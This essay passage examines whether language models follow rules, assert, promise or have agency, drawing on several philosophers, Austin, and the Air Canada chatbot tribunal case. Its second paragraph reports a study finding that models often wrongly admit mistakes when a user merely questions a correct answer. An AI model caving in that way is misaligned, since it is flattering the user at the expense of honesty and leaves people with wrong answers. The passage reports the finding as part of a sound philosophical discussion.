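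An ordinary chess program lists the legal moves and picks one of them, so it never breaks the rules. This is not evidence that it follows them, because it cannot make an illegal move. A language model sometimes outputs an illegal move. If someone tells it that bishops cannot move like that, it may withdraw the move, explain the rule and choose another. It can also discuss what winning is and whether chess resembles tennis. It therefore represents much of what Davidson thought a chess player needs, though he distinguished between representing information and having it.

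However, withdrawing a move when someone objects is weak evidence that a model is following the rules. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that language models often wrongly admitted to mistakes when a user merely questioned a correct answer. A player who takes back legal moves as readily as illegal ones is responding to the objection rather than to the rules. A better test is whether the model defends a legal move when someone wrongly calls it illegal.

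### Assertions and promises

People are answerable for what they say in conversation, and Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models do not say anything in this sense. He thinks that using language is almost always acting, and that acting requires intentions. In his view, only autonomous organisms can have intentions, whereas a language model is a mechanism serving purposes that come from outside it. He allows that these models have taken a first step towards constituting themselves and that later ones might become agents. His argument depends on the premise that only autonomous organisms can have intentions, which faces much the same difficulties as the view that an agent must keep itself alive.

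In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn think that an entity can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are, and if those it deals with can sanction it. They do not require it to have a living body. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, since the function of its outputs is to continue a text, whether or not the text is true. Further training for correctness may give its outputs the right function, but Butlin and Viebahn think such models still fail the second condition. People can use a model to make assertions on their behalf, as a minister uses a press officer.

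The condition about sanctions explains why assertion is more than producing true sentences. A friend who tells you that the last train leaves at midnight risks losing your trust if it leaves at eleven. It is hard to see what a model risks if it forgets each conversation when the conversation ends. An AI agent with a lasting record, whose later choices depended on whether people still relied on it, would come closer to meeting the condition.

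Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no improvement in a model's abilities would be enough for it to commit itself to anything. Committing oneself means having a position in a practice whose members can challenge one another, demand reasons and impose consequences. In conversations with language models, he argues, only the people have such a position. They decide whether an output is correct, and they answer for what they do with it. He accepts Lindsey's results but says they concern what causes a model's reports, and a report can be accurate without committing anyone to anything. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine the position it now lacks.

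This is most convincing about promises. J. L. Austin distinguished between two ways in which acts performed by speaking can go wrong. Someone who promises to pay without intending to has still made a promise, but a passer-by who smashes a bottle against a ship and announces its name has not named it, because he is not entitled to. When a chatbot with no memory and no clock outputs "I promise to remind you on Friday", its output seems more like the passer-by's announcement than the insincere promise, because nobody can hold the chatbot to it if no reminder comes.

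Someone else may be bound by what a machine says, though. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. He had good reason to rely on this, but the airline's policy did not allow it, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate him and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

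### Does agency lie between people?

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), argue that it is a mistake to look for agency inside a system. They see agency as a status that people give one another, which can vary with the observer and the situation, rather than a property that a model can have more or less of. They draw on anthropologists who describe agency along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, shaping it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise and blame, and having rights and duties.

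Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an artificial agent from the 1990s. All six included some kind of flexibility, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any part of accountability. They suggest testing current systems by asking whether we would blame an AI agent, whether it can answer for what it did, and whether we would give it a gift and expect one back. They doubt that a model's explanations after the event count as answering for what it did, and cite Turpin's results. They also warn of "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by blaming their products, and propose that regulators license AI agents, as California has licensed driverless cars.

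Timaite and Castelle are right that accountability depends on other people, and Air Canada's case shows why the warning matters. But it does not follow that agency also depends on other people. American courts once refused to hear enslaved people testify against white defendants. An enslaved woman who told a judge what she had seen was still asserting it, and a judge who ignored her was wrong about her. Timaite and Castelle could reply that other enslaved people treated her as an agent. But on their view, she would then have been an agent for those people and not for the judge, which makes it hard to see what mistake the judge made.

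How people treat a machine's output can still determine what it counts as and who must answer for it. A driverless car's flashing indicator is a signal by convention, just as a driver's arm out of the window is, even if he is only cooling it. If a government gave AI agents bank accounts and let people sue them, some of their outputs might become binding promises, much as a company can now make a contract. But these practices cannot supply an intention. An auctioneer may take a man's scratching his nose for a bid, and the rules of the auction may even oblige him to pay for the painting, though he only meant to scratch his nose.
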